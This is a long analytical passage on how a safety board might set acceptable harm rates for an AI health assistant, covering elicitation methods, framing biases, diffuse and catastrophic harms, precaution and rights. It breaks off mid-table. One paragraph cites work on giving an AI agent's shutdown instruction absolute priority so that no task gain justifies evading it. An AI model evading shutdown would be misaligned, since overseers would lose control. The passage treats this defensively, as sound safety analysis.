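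Otway and Cohen then tried to reproduce the results from Starr's own data. Risk rose as the benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and to the power of about 6 for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would justify 3.5 times the risk for voluntary activities and 64 times for involuntary ones. The two fitted lines crossed, so no single ratio separated voluntary risks from involuntary ones. The involuntary line depended on only three data points, and one of them, the benefit of electricity, could be about $1,000 or $100 per person depending on how it was calculated. The cube rule for miners did not hold either. After Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as pay for the work itself, the rest of the wage rose in proportion to the risk.

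They doubted that any such simple law existed, and they didn't offer their own exponents as better laws. They also noted that Starr had attached caveats to his results.

A more basic problem is that people who run a risk don't necessarily accept it. A miner may have no other job to go to. Someone who asks a chatbot about heart medicine at midnight may not know how often the chatbot harms people, or may have found every clinic closed. Starr nevertheless based a standard on everyday risks. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes his proposed upper limit for nuclear power, a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 per person, which he considered normal in routine living.

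Existing risks are more useful to the board as a comparison than as a standard. If telephone advice lines cause 3 serious harms per 10,000 calls, a limit of 1 per 10,000 for the assistant is strict by comparison, and the board should be able to explain why it wants that limit.

### Asking people directly

In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked 76 people about the acceptability of risks. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and some members' husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with nearly the same wording in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

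Some participants judged the benefits to society of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, and others judged the risk of death. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item with twice the risk got 20. Everyone then said whether the present risk of each item was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be. If the risk wasn't acceptable, they wrote down how many times safer the item would have to be, or how many times riskier it could be.

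The instructions defined a risk as acceptable when making the activity safer would not justify restricting or changing it. Dividing a person's perceived risk by how many times safer they want the activity to be gives their acceptable level. Someone who scores an activity's risk at 60 and wants it three times safer has an acceptable level of 20. The board could ask about a known harm rate instead. Someone who wants an assistant with a harm rate of 1 to be twice as safe would then be proposing a limit of 0.5.

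Participants in the 1978 study generally thought current risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. They saw little relationship between the 30 items' current risks and benefits. But the risk levels they called acceptable rose with the benefits, as Starr had claimed. They also rated each risk on nine qualities, such as how new it was and how much people could control it. The ratings mostly reflected two underlying factors: how much dread a risk evoked and how poorly people understood it.

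Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans online in 2013 and found that the ranking of the risks had hardly changed in 35 years. Dread had more influence than in the original study. The participants got $3 for about 90 minutes' work, so some may not have thought hard about every item, although the researchers excluded people who clearly hadn't read the instructions.

Participants in the repeat study agreed less about acceptability than about risks or benefits. On a scale where 1 means that everyone ranks the items identically, agreement was 0.50 for benefits and 0.37 for risks. Agreement on acceptability, measured by asking how much safer or riskier each item should be, was 0.28 in one group and 0.21 in the other. A board that reports only the average answer would hide most of this disagreement.

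Slovic and colleagues report that critics also questioned the purpose of such studies. One objection was that questionnaires about individual perceptions ignore the social processes that determine which risks a society fears. Another was that the real dispute is about the legitimacy of institutions and the fair distribution of hazards. Slovic and colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk can inform policy even if it can't resolve every question. That seems right, but it means a survey gives the board evidence about people's values without authorizing it to impose the risk.

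### Trading harm against money and other harms

Willingness to pay puts a price on a small change in risk. *Your Money or Your Life*, in The New Republic, explains that American wage studies find workers earn about $61 a year more for facing a yearly accident risk of 1 in 100,000. Multiplying $61 by 100,000 gives $6.1 million, which regulators use as the value of preventing one death. This figure prices a small reduction in risk for many people, not the amount any one person would accept in exchange for certain death.

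A survey can do the same for the health assistant. Halving a serious-harm rate of 1 per 10,000 conversations lowers the average user's yearly chance of serious harm from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 400. If users would pay an average of £50 a year for that reduction, they value preventing one serious harm at £50 × 400, or £20,000. The board could then subtract the cost of harm from the assistant's other benefits in pounds. However, a person with half the income may offer half as much even though they dread hospital just as much, so the average gives more weight to richer users' preferences.

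A choice experiment estimates how much people would pay for a lower harm rate by having them choose between products. Each participant sees many pairs of assistants that differ in harm rate, monthly cost and perhaps waiting time, and picks one from each pair. The analyst then fits a statistical model to find the weights on these attributes that best predict the choices. Suppose people split evenly between an assistant with a harm rate of 0.5 for £12 a month and one with a rate of 1 for £4. This suggests that the typical user would pay about £8 a month more for the safer assistant. But an even split could also mean that half the users would pay almost anything for safety and the other half nothing, so the analyst has to look at individuals' choices across many pairs.

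Swing weighting compares several harms without using money. The interviewer states a worst plausible level for each harm and asks which harm the participant would most like to reduce from that level to zero. That reduction gets 100 points, and the participant scores the other reductions relative to it.

| Harm per 10,000 conversations | Improvement | Points | Points per unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
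| Deaths | 0.1 to 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Hospital admissions | 2 to 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Privacy breaches | 20 to 0 | 20 | 1 |

On these answers, one death counts as much as 50 admissions or 1,000 privacy breaches. Getting these weights requires stating the range, because if participants were asked only how important privacy is, their answers would depend on how many breaches they had in mind.

The way harms are listed can still influence the weights people give them. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which people estimated how often different problems keep a car from starting. When the researchers removed three of the six named causes from a diagram of the causes, the share assigned to "all other problems" should have risen sixfold, but it only doubled. Experienced mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing causes. In a related test,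 people attributed about 30% more failures to a set of problems when it appeared as two categories instead of one. A company could therefore make privacy look less important by combining all privacy breaches into one item while dividing injuries into five, so the board should test at least two versions of its list.

### One elicitation step by step

Asking people to choose between gambles reveals the shape of the acceptability function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, one can score the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average score. An answer about a gamble then gives an equation for a(r).

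The board begins by fixing the ends of the scale at a(0) = 1 and a(2) = 0, with rates again in serious harms per 10,000 conversations. It then asks a member: "The assistant's true rate is either 0 or 2, with an even chance of each. Which known rate would be just as acceptable?" If the answer is x, then

a(x) = ½ × a(0) + ½ × a(2) = 0.5

People who find it hard to name a rate can compare the gamble with a known rate of 0.5, then with 1.5, and so on until they reach a rate, x, at which they find it hard to choose. Asking again with an even chance of 0 or x gives the rate that scores 0.75, and asking with an even chance of x or 2 gives the rate that scores 0.25.

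| Shape | Answer x (score 0.5) | Even chance of 0 or x (score 0.75) | Even chance of x or 2 (score 0.25) | Preferred model, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 − r/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Tie |
| Concave, 1 − r²/4 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.73 | A |
| Convex, e^(−r) rescaled to reach 0 at r = 2 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.05 | B |

A higher answer shows more aversion to uncertainty, though it may sound more lenient. The gamble has an average rate of 1, and someone who answers 1.41 would accept a known rate of 1.41 to avoid it. With 50 million conversations a year, that means accepting about 7,100 serious harms for certain instead of an even chance of none or 10,000. The interviewer should point out that this is about 2,100 more harms a year on average. Some people will then lower their answer towards 1, and others will have a reason to keep it.

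Suppose a pharmacist on the board answers 1.4, 1.0 and 1.7 to the three questions. These answers are close to the concave function. A consistency question checks them against each other: "Which known rate is as acceptable as an even chance of 1.0 or 1.7?" Her earlier answers give those two rates scores of 0.75 and 0.25. The average is 0.5, which is the score of 1.4, so she should say 1.4, but she says 1.2.

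The interviewer should show the pharmacist the conflict in terms of harm, as a known 6,000 serious harms a year against a known 7,000, and ask which answer she wants to keep. Quietly averaging the two to 1.3 would record a view she has never expressed. When asked, she may realise that a rate of 2 alarmed her in the first question and that she now prefers 1.2 there as well. If so, the interviewer has to repeat the second and third questions, because both used her old answer of 1.4.

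If she stands by both answers, no single function describes her view, and the board can score the models with each. A simple family of curves that pass through the fixed ends is

a(r) = 1 − (r/2)^k, with k = ln 0.5 / ln(x/2)

An answer of 1.2 gives k = 1.36, and 1.4 gives k = 1.94. Model A is better with both curves, by the equivalent of about 100 serious harms a year with the first and over 300 with the second, so the contradiction between her answers doesn't affect the choice. If she had answered 0.9 and 1.1, one model would have been better with the first curve and the other with the second. In that case, the board should treat A and B as tied on her values.

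The gamble questions determine the shape of her curve but not the minimum score for release. To set the minimum, the board needs to ask her for the highest known rate at which she would still release the assistant. If she says 1 and her curve has k = 1.36, the minimum is a(1) = 0.61. A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.70, so both pass.

### How questions distort the answers

People often give similar answers regardless of how many are harmed. In an American experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what their households would pay to prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average offers were about $80, $78 and $88. One explanation is that people imagine a single bird covered in oil and state how much they care about that image.

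The board can test for the same problem by asking one group about preventing 500 serious harms a year and another about preventing 5,000. If the two groups give nearly equal answers, the board should not use those answers to set weights. Answers usually differ more when one person is asked both questions, but that may only be because the person noticed that the numbers were different and felt obliged to respond to the difference.

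People find it hard to tell small probabilities apart, and the format of a question can affect their answers more than the size of the risk does. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues report, people who estimated the death rate from influenza directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others were told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many die. Their average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000, so two equivalent questions produced answers that differed more than sixtyfold.

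People's answers also shift towards the first number they see. In one study, before estimating how many Americans die of various causes, some participants learned that car accidents kill 50,000 a year and others that electrocution kills 1,000. Both figures were true, but the second group gave lower estimates for most causes, sometimes by as much as a factor of five. A survey that opens with the board's proposed limit of 1 per 10,000 will probably get answers close to that limit.

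Framing changes preferences even when people understand the numbers. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and asked respondents to choose between two programmes for fighting it. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die for certain, 22% chose it. People may therefore answer the board's gamble question differently if it is worded as "an even chance of no harm" rather than "an even chance of 10,000 injuries".

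The period over which a risk is stated also affects how people judge it. A fatal accident happens about once in 3.5 million car trips, so wearing a seat belt on any one trip may seem pointless. Over 50 years of driving, the chance of death is about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33%. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts and air bags than people who considered single trips.

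For the health assistant, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per conversation is equivalent to 1 in 200 per year for the average user, or about 18% over 40 years. No single format is the correct one, so a questionnaire can show all three along with the total of 5,000 harms a year. The board should trust an answer more if it stays the same when the formats are shown in a different order.

### Errors to correct or values to respect

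People also judge risks by qualities other than the number of deaths. Slovic and colleagues found that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted its risk reduced and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Their judgements also depended on whether the risk was controllable and voluntary. Experts' judgements of risk followed the expected number of deaths per year much more closely than lay people's did.

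On one view, these reactions are mistakes that policy should not copy. Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue in *Risk within Reason* that society gives too much weight to improbable but striking risks, and to new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, and too little to the risks of cars and diet. They would judge policies by the number of lives saved. If £10 million could prevent either one death from a dreaded cause or ten from an ordinary one, choosing the first would mean nine more deaths, and the public's relief would not benefit the people who died.

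The studies of causes of death give this view some support. Participants judged that accidents killed as many people as disease did, although disease killed about 15 times as many. They tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Newspapers had a similar bias, publishing about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease, even though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. A person who wants strict rules because they overestimate a risk is mistaken about the facts, and better information might change their answer.

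Slovic and colleagues argue that public fears of nuclear power need not be irrational. Experts disagreed about the facts and had been wrong before, for instance when doctors treated enlarged tonsils with radiation. Lay people could estimate annual deaths reasonably well when asked, but when asked about "risk", they also considered the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. Calling this an error requires showing that only annual deaths should matter, which cannot be done by counting deaths.

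The board can resolve part of the dispute by separating people's beliefs from their values, although dread often combines the two. Many opponents of nuclear power expected a serious reactor accident within their lifetimes, with hundreds of thousands of deaths or more. If they were wrong, the correction belongs in the risk distribution. If they accepted a lower estimate and still wanted stricter limits for nuclear power, they would be expressing a value, which the board could include in a(r).

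A similar test works for most of the other reactions. Nobody, on reflection, prefers influenza deaths per 100,000 cases to the same deaths as a national total, so a sixtyfold difference between formats is an error. The reaction to voluntariness more plausibly reflects a value. A patient who chooses the assistant over a telephone line has accepted its risks in a way that a patient whose hospital has closed the line has not. The board could reasonably set a lower limit for the second patient, but it should choose the size of the difference openly rather than borrow Starr's factor of 1,000.

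Dread is the hardest case because people can still feel it when they have correct information. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor caused no immediate deaths but greatly damaged the nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people took it as a sign of future trouble. An AI failure can also be a sign of future trouble, because thousands of users may be relying on the same faulty model. In that case, the board should raise its estimate of future harm before it adds any weight for dread. If it still wants to add some, it should tell participants how many more ordinary injuries they would be accepting in exchange.

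### Asking the public about AI

Surveys about AI often measure how worried people are or how likely they think harm is, but neither shows how much risk people would accept. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, for example, experts estimated the probability of catastrophe. Two of them could both say 10%, while one would accept that risk for the benefits and the other would not accept even 1%.

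The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a public exercise that came closer to measuring values. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans, selected to match the population on age, sex, income and region, chose between pairs of statements about what AI safety should involve, and could add their own. The top statement out of 136 was that people should understand AI fully and not rely on something they don't understand. A call to get rid of regulations ranked last. Statements about oversight and governance scored higher on average than those about any particular type of risk.

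The votes show people's priorities, but not how much risk they would accept. Two people could both rank misuse first even if one would ban a model for a single case and the other would tolerate hundreds. The organisers also removed statements they considered impossible to act on, such as one saying that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. That was reasonable for choosing which tests to develop, but doing the same in a survey of tolerance would exclude the views of people who find no level of risk acceptable.

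Six participants later discussed the results with OpenAI, which had agreed to respond to them. They described their habits in more detail than a vote allows, and one compared relying on ChatGPT to losing the ability to navigate without GPS. But the organisers recruited them from the first few volunteers, so they were not a representative panel.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that setting risk tolerances for AI requires democratic deliberation, and that AI companies have been setting their own instead. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk. For the health assistant, the company's engineers can estimate that A causes 0.8 serious harms per 10,000 conversations, but patients and the public have at least as good a claim to decide whether that is too many.

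Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a risk threshold for AI in defence, partly because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A panel on the health assistant is likely to propose a similar threshold, such as "no more dangerous than a pharmacist". The comparison is a useful baseline for marginal risk, but it isn't enough to set the limit, because one pharmacist's mistake harms a few patients while a fault in the assistant could harm every user who asks the same question.

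A deliberative panel gives people time to think about such points. Each member could get a page on the assistant and one on each alternative, with the same facts in the same order, then answer the direct and gamble questions alone. The group would then question doctors, patients and the company and discuss its reasons, and each member would answer again in private. Confident speakers and the choice of witnesses can sway a panel, so the organisers should compare its answers with those of a second panel that heard different witnesses. They should also keep every member's answers from both rounds, including any refusal to name an acceptable rate.

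## Harms that are diffuse, rare or hard to quantify

The methods so far assume that the safety board can count a harm, estimate how often it happens and ask people how acceptable each rate would be. Diffuse harms, such as lost trust or weakened skills, are hard to count. For rare catastrophes, the board has no record from which to estimate a rate. Harms to rights, dignity or democracy are hard to place on the same scale as injuries. These difficulties need different remedies, because a better estimate of a rate doesn't help people judge how bad a loss of dignity is.

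### Small harms that add up

Suppose the health assistant makes some users so reliant on it that they stop trusting their own judgement about when to see a doctor. If this happened in 8 of every 100,000 conversations, a reviewer reading transcripts would probably never notice it. But in a service with 10 million conversations a day, it would happen 800 times a day, or 292,000 times a year.

Real systems produce similar figures. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this potential. The study rated potential for harm, and actual harm was less common. Software development made up about 40% of use but posed very little risk, so the overall average understates the rate in riskier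 subjects.

How the event is defined can make a diffuse harm look negligible or inevitable. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the probability that one interaction causes harm is usually low, while the probability that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher. A company that wants to avoid regulation can choose whichever definition suits it, a practice they call "risk hacking". They recommend requiring estimates under several definitions. For a diffuse harm, the most useful figure is probably the number of people affected in a year, which neither probability provides.

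That number is hard to find because victims may not notice the harm and it can have other causes. Suppose 30% of people can't tell when chest pain is an emergency, and the assistant raises the share to 31% among its users. With a million users, 10,000 more people are in danger, and none of them could trace the gap in their knowledge to the assistant. A survey would need about 33,000 users and 33,000 similar non-users to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company could make the groups similar by offering the assistant to randomly chosen people first, but it can't do that after everyone has access.

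Rules for reporting AI incidents are poorly suited to diffuse harms. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested their own criteria for when an incident needs an international response on ten cases. In two of the cases, the harm accumulated over many incidents. One was the use of the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour, and the other was psychological harm from chatbots. The criteria caught both because they let assessors group incidents that share a root cause. By contrast, California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, has no provision for adding incidents together. One of its thresholds is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

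After the incidents were grouped, it was still unclear how severe they were. On a five-level scale with numerical descriptions, both cases reached level 3 in several categories of harm but level 4 in none, and the criteria included no method for combining harm across categories. Escalation required level 4, but Gomez and colleagues still recorded both cases as severe enough to escalate. The result therefore seems to rest more on the assessors' judgement of the total harm than on the scale.

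### Population limits, budgets and alarms

A population-level limit caps the share of people a system may harm in a given period. The board might allow the assistant to make at most 1 in 1,000 users unduly reliant on it each year. At 0.8 cases per 10,000 conversations and 50 conversations per user, about 4 in 1,000 would be affected, so the assistant would fail. This limit's weakness is that someone has to work out how many cases the assistant caused. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. But many people in any population that large have these risk factors anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

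A cumulative budget caps the total harm from all releases and updates. At 800 cases a day, the assistant would use up an annual budget of 100,000 cases in 125 days, and the company would then have to restrict the service or fix the problem. A budget prevents a series of small increases from passing unnoticed, but it fails if the harm appears late. If users take a year to lose a skill, the company could exceed its budget several times before anyone measures the loss. Separate budgets also add up, so ten companies that each stay within a budget of 100,000 cases could together cause a million.

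Monitored indicators are measurements that should change when the harm changes, such as the share of users who ask the assistant about every minor symptom. Gomez and colleagues recommend them for "standing conditions", continuing harms with no clear beginning or end. An alarm triggered by the presence of such a harm would never stop. Banks have a similar problem with fraud, and they respond when losses exceed a set tolerance. Doing the same for AI would require companies to agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously and set tolerances for unusual increases. At present, companies publish occasional studies that use different definitions, so nobody can compare the results or establish a reliable baseline.

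An alarm for unusual change can also miss a harm that is stable but too high, or one that rises slowly. If the company resets its baseline every quarter and the alarm responds to increases of 20%, the harm could grow by 15% a quarter and triple in two years without setting off the alarm. The board should therefore combine the alarm with a fixed ceiling on the harm.

Indicators can also measure a hazard without showing that it leads to harm. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of AI ethics measures, found 104 measures related to the portrayal of social groups and 198 related to the distribution of resources and opportunities. These measure attributes of a system that signal a hazard, such as how often a group appears in its output. Indicators used for harms to democracy have the same limitation. Gomez and colleagues cite an audit in which ten major chatbots repeated claims from a pro-Kremlin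 network of websites 33% of the time. That is worrying, but it doesn't show how many readers believed the claims or changed their votes.

### Rare catastrophes and the upper end of the range

For a rare catastrophe, experts may be able to give only a very wide range of probabilities. Suppose they put the yearly probability that a faulty update kills 1,000 patients between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, and think each factor of ten within that range is equally likely to contain the true value. This is a log-uniform distribution. For a range from a to b, its median and mean are

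median = √(ab), mean = (b − a)/ln(b/a)

The median is 1 in 10,000 and the mean is about 1 in 920, or 11 times the median. Values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 have a quarter of the probability but contribute 90% of the mean.

| Range of yearly probability | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 920 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,380 |
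| 1 in a million to 1 in 10 | 1 in 3,160 | 1 in 115 |

Making the lower end a hundred times smaller reduces the mean by only a third, while making the upper end ten times larger multiplies it by eight. The board should therefore focus mostly on the upper end and ask what evidence rules out a probability of 1 in 10.

The choice between median and mean can decide whether a safeguard is worth buying. Suppose a safeguard that eliminates the risk costs £1 million a year, and the board uses HSE's figure of £1.65 million for preventing a death. The safeguard is worth £165,000 a year using the median estimate of 0.1 deaths prevented, but £1.8 million using the mean of about 1.1. If every death counts equally, the mean is the right figure because it is the expected number of deaths.

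Experience corrects such estimates slowly. Ten years without the catastrophe would lower the mean only from about 1 in 920 to 1 in 960.

### Fat tails

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some catastrophes this kind of calculation has no stable answer. He started from the fact that nobody knows exactly how widely outcomes vary. Under a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, the chance of an outcome six standard deviations below the average is about 1 in a billion. If an analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from five observations, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,100, because the true spread may be much wider than the data suggest. The resulting distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.

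Losses also matter more as people get poorer. Weitzman measured this with the value of an extra unit of consumption, C^(−η), where C is future consumption relative to today's. With η = 2, an extra pound is worth 100 times as much to a society that has lost 90% of its consumption, and 10,000 times as much to one that has lost 99%. How much society should give up now to protect the future depends on the average of C^(−η) across possible futures. If the growth rate of consumption has a fat tail, the probability of worse outcomes shrinks more slowly than C^(−η) grows, so the average is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data makes the average finite.

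Weitzman avoided the infinity by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum, which he derived from how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. Depending on that amount, the minimum could be 1% or 0.1% of today's consumption, and the value of protection changes greatly with the minimum. He argued that an analyst can remove the infinity by choosing a limit, but the result will still depend on which limit they choose.

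Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs special assumptions. The loss from zero consumption has to be infinite, and either the tails have to be very fat or people have to be extremely averse to risk. Nordhaus also found that the tail of historical collapses in consumption did not appear fat enough. Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argues that it makes little sense for the value of an extra unit of consumption to grow without limit. If that value has a limit, its average is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can even justify paying more for protection than a fat-tailed one.

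Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, but that doesn't answer Weitzman's point about the limit. An acceptability function from 0 to 1 always gives a finite average, and the level of harm at which it reaches 0 has the same role as Weitzman's minimum. If the function reaches 0 at 1,000 deaths, an accident that kills a million people gets the same score as one that kills 1,000. The board therefore has to choose that level deliberately and check how much the decision depends on it.

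Nordhaus gives a practical way to check whether very rare events matter to a decision. An engineer might set building rules by considering only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then repeat the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the best rule stops changing as the cut-off falls, the engineer can ignore the remaining, rarer earthquakes, but if it keeps changing, those earthquakes dominate the decision.

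The board can do the same with accidents. Suppose an accident that kills 10 people has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, which means 0.1 expected deaths a year. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident 20 times less likely, accidents that kill 100 people add 0.05 expected deaths, those that kill 1,000 add 0.025, and so on, and the total never exceeds 0.2. If each tenfold increase makes an accident only five times less likely, the next three sizes add 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the total depends almost entirely on the largest accident the board considers.

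Weitzman excluded risks for which strong prior knowledge limits the total damage. The health assistant's risk is probably one of them, because its wrong answers can't injure many more people than use it. The damage from a model that could help someone design a pathogen has no such limit.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some people would ignore any probability below a cut-off. The best argument for this is that remote possibilities can otherwise determine every decision. Nordhaus imagines spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid. If extinction is infinitely bad, the money is well spent even when the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^20. Nordhaus considers this unrealistic because societies tolerate tiny risks of destruction when preventing them would be ruinously expensive. Treating extinction as a finite loss solves this case, but a large enough finite loss can create nearly the same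 problem.

Whether a catastrophe falls below a probability cut-off can depend on how finely its causes are divided. Suppose the board ignores anything with a probability below 1 in a million a year. If a catastrophe has ten separate causes, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million a year, the board would ignore every cause, even though their total probability is about 1 in 200,000. Before using a cut-off, the board should add up the probabilities of all the causes of the same outcome, across all the systems it is responsible for.

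Tiny estimates are also less reliable than they look. If an analyst calculates a probability of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is wrong and the true probability is 1 in 10,000, that possibility alone adds 1 in 10 million to the overall probability, which is 100 times the original estimate. A cut-off is most defensible for risks such as asteroid strikes, where scientists have long records and good models, and least defensible for new technologies.

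### Precaution and severe uncertainty

A precautionary rule calls for protection before the evidence of harm is conclusive. Gasiola and colleagues note that the precautionary principle had a key role in EU environmental, health and safety law, where it justified preventive measures under scientific uncertainty. The strictest form of the rule forbids any action that might lead to catastrophe unless someone can show that it will not.

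That version can forbid every option. Nobody can prove that the health assistant will never give the same fatal advice to thousands of people, or that withholding it is safe, since it might have been the first to detect a new epidemic in users' symptoms. A board that applies the rule only to release excludes the harms of waiting before assessing them.

Weaker versions of the rule avoid this. The board can require evidence that a catastrophe is plausible before the rule applies, and apply the same test to catastrophes that delay might cause. It can also prefer reversible options, such as a trial with 1,000 patients. EU law is closer to these versions because it bases precaution on a risk assessment. The weaker versions are sensible but less decisive than the strict rule, because the board still has to compare the harms of acting and waiting.

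Sometimes the evidence doesn't support even a rough range of probabilities. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality*, call this severe uncertainty and argue that general-purpose AI often creates it. They divide risk into the hazard, the people exposed to it and how vulnerable those people are. Developers can't list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, so they can't estimate any of the three parts well. Before release, developers might foresee that criminals will use a model to write malware but have no basis for saying how likely that is. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that most organisations don't systematically list possible misuses, so some of this uncertainty is avoidable.

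A decision to release a system implies a judgement about the probability of catastrophe, even if nobody states one. Suppose releasing a system brings £1 million a year in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost £1 billion. A board that weighs every pound equally and releases the system is acting as if the yearly probability were below 1 in 1,000. If it can't defend that figure, it should limit exposure. It could cap the number of users, keep the system away from the most vulnerable, and expand only when monitoring at the present scale has produced enough evidence. The board can set these limits without estimating a probability, but they fail if commercial pressure leads it to raise the cap before it has that evidence.

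### Rights and the order of severity and probability

The EU AI Act's definition of risk covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety. In its impact assessment for the law, the European Commission concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money. Gasiola and colleagues think this goes too far as a general objection to measurement. Courts put sums on some violations. An EU court, for example, ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. Courts also rank rights whenever they decide that one outweighs another in a particular case.

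Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a severity-first method, in which the regulator considers how badly a system could interfere with rights before considering how likely that is. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying severity by likelihood applies here. Suppose the health assistant reveals a patient's HIV status to an employer in 1 of 10 million conversations and gives a patronising answer in 1 of 50. Even if the disclosure is 1,000 times as bad, the patronising answers contribute 200 times as much expected harm. A severity-first board would examine the disclosure first and might never estimate the rate of patronising answers.

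The Act fits this reading in part. It bans police from using live facial recognition and similar identification in public places, with exceptions, without requiring an estimate of how likely harm is in each case. A low probability of harm can matter later, for instance when a system on the high-risk list turns out to pose no significant risk in its actual use. Gasiola and colleagues combine this method with a balancing test that compares the risk with the benefits of the system's purpose, and compares the remaining risk with the cost of regulation.

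Gasiola and colleagues' severity-first method can discard diffuse harms because each instance is mild, but their account of events provides a correction. Harm to mental health looks trivial if a regulator rates the severity of one social media post, but it may pass the severity test if the regulator rates the combined effect of a year's posts on a population. A severity-first rule therefore has to specify whether severity refers to one interaction or to the total.

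### Constructed scales and untradeable limits

A constructed scale describes levels of harm in words when there is no natural unit such as deaths. The board could use one for breaches of medical privacy and set a separate limit for each level.

| Level | What happens | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stranger learns that someone used the assistant | 1 in 10,000 conversations |
| 2 | A relative learns about a minor condition | 1 in 100,000 |
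| 3 | An employer learns about a stigmatised condition | 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | A disclosure leads to violence or arrest | Suspend the feature after one case |

As with other severity grades, the board shouldn't average the levels. It also has to explain where the scale starts. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) argues that whoever designs a measurement should justify the point at which a trivial difference becomes a harm that needs a response. The board can test the scale's wording by asking two people to rate the same 50 cases independently. If they often disagree, the limits mean little. Verifying the limit at level 3 would take about 30 million conversations without a breach, so that limit can only work as a rule for monitoring after release.

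Some harms seem too serious to trade for any amount of convenience. Lexicographic preferences express this by ranking options on the most important criterion and using the next one only to break ties. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies them to an AI agent that must obey an instruction to shut down. If obeying has absolute priority, no gain on the agent's task can justify evading the instruction.

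Giving a right strict priority works well for a clear instruction, but a release decision involves probabilities. Suppose two assistants have chances of 1.00 and 1.01 in a million of violating a right, and the second causes 5,000 fewer serious injuries a year. Under strict priority, the board must choose the first. Two estimates are almost never exactly equal, so the injuries would almost never affect the choice. The usual solution is to set a fixed limit, such as 2 in a million, and treat options below it as equal on that right. This is workable, but the right no longer has strict priority, because the board accepts some chance of violating it in return for the benefits.

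### When people can't compare two harms

A board member may neither prefer one harm to another nor consider them equally bad. Economists call such preferences incomplete. A small improvement to one option can distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference. Suppose the member can't choose between an assistant that causes 10 privacy breaches and one that causes 2 hospital admissions. If she were indifferent, preventing one of the breaches would make her prefer the first assistant. If she still can't choose after that change, her preferences are incomplete.

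Benavoli and colleagues show that a person who can't compare two options looks irrational when forced to choose, since she may pick at random and reverse herself the next time. Developers often train language models on forced choices between pairs of answers, so they may mistake an inability to compare for an error. A board that surveys patients can avoid this by offering "I can't compare these" as an answer.

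Incomplete preferences can still rule out some options. Suppose the board agrees only that a privacy breach is between 0.05 and 0.5 times as bad as a hospital admission. Three assistants have the following rates per million conversations.

| Assistant | Admissions | Breaches | Total if a breach counts 0.05 | Total if a breach counts 0.5 |
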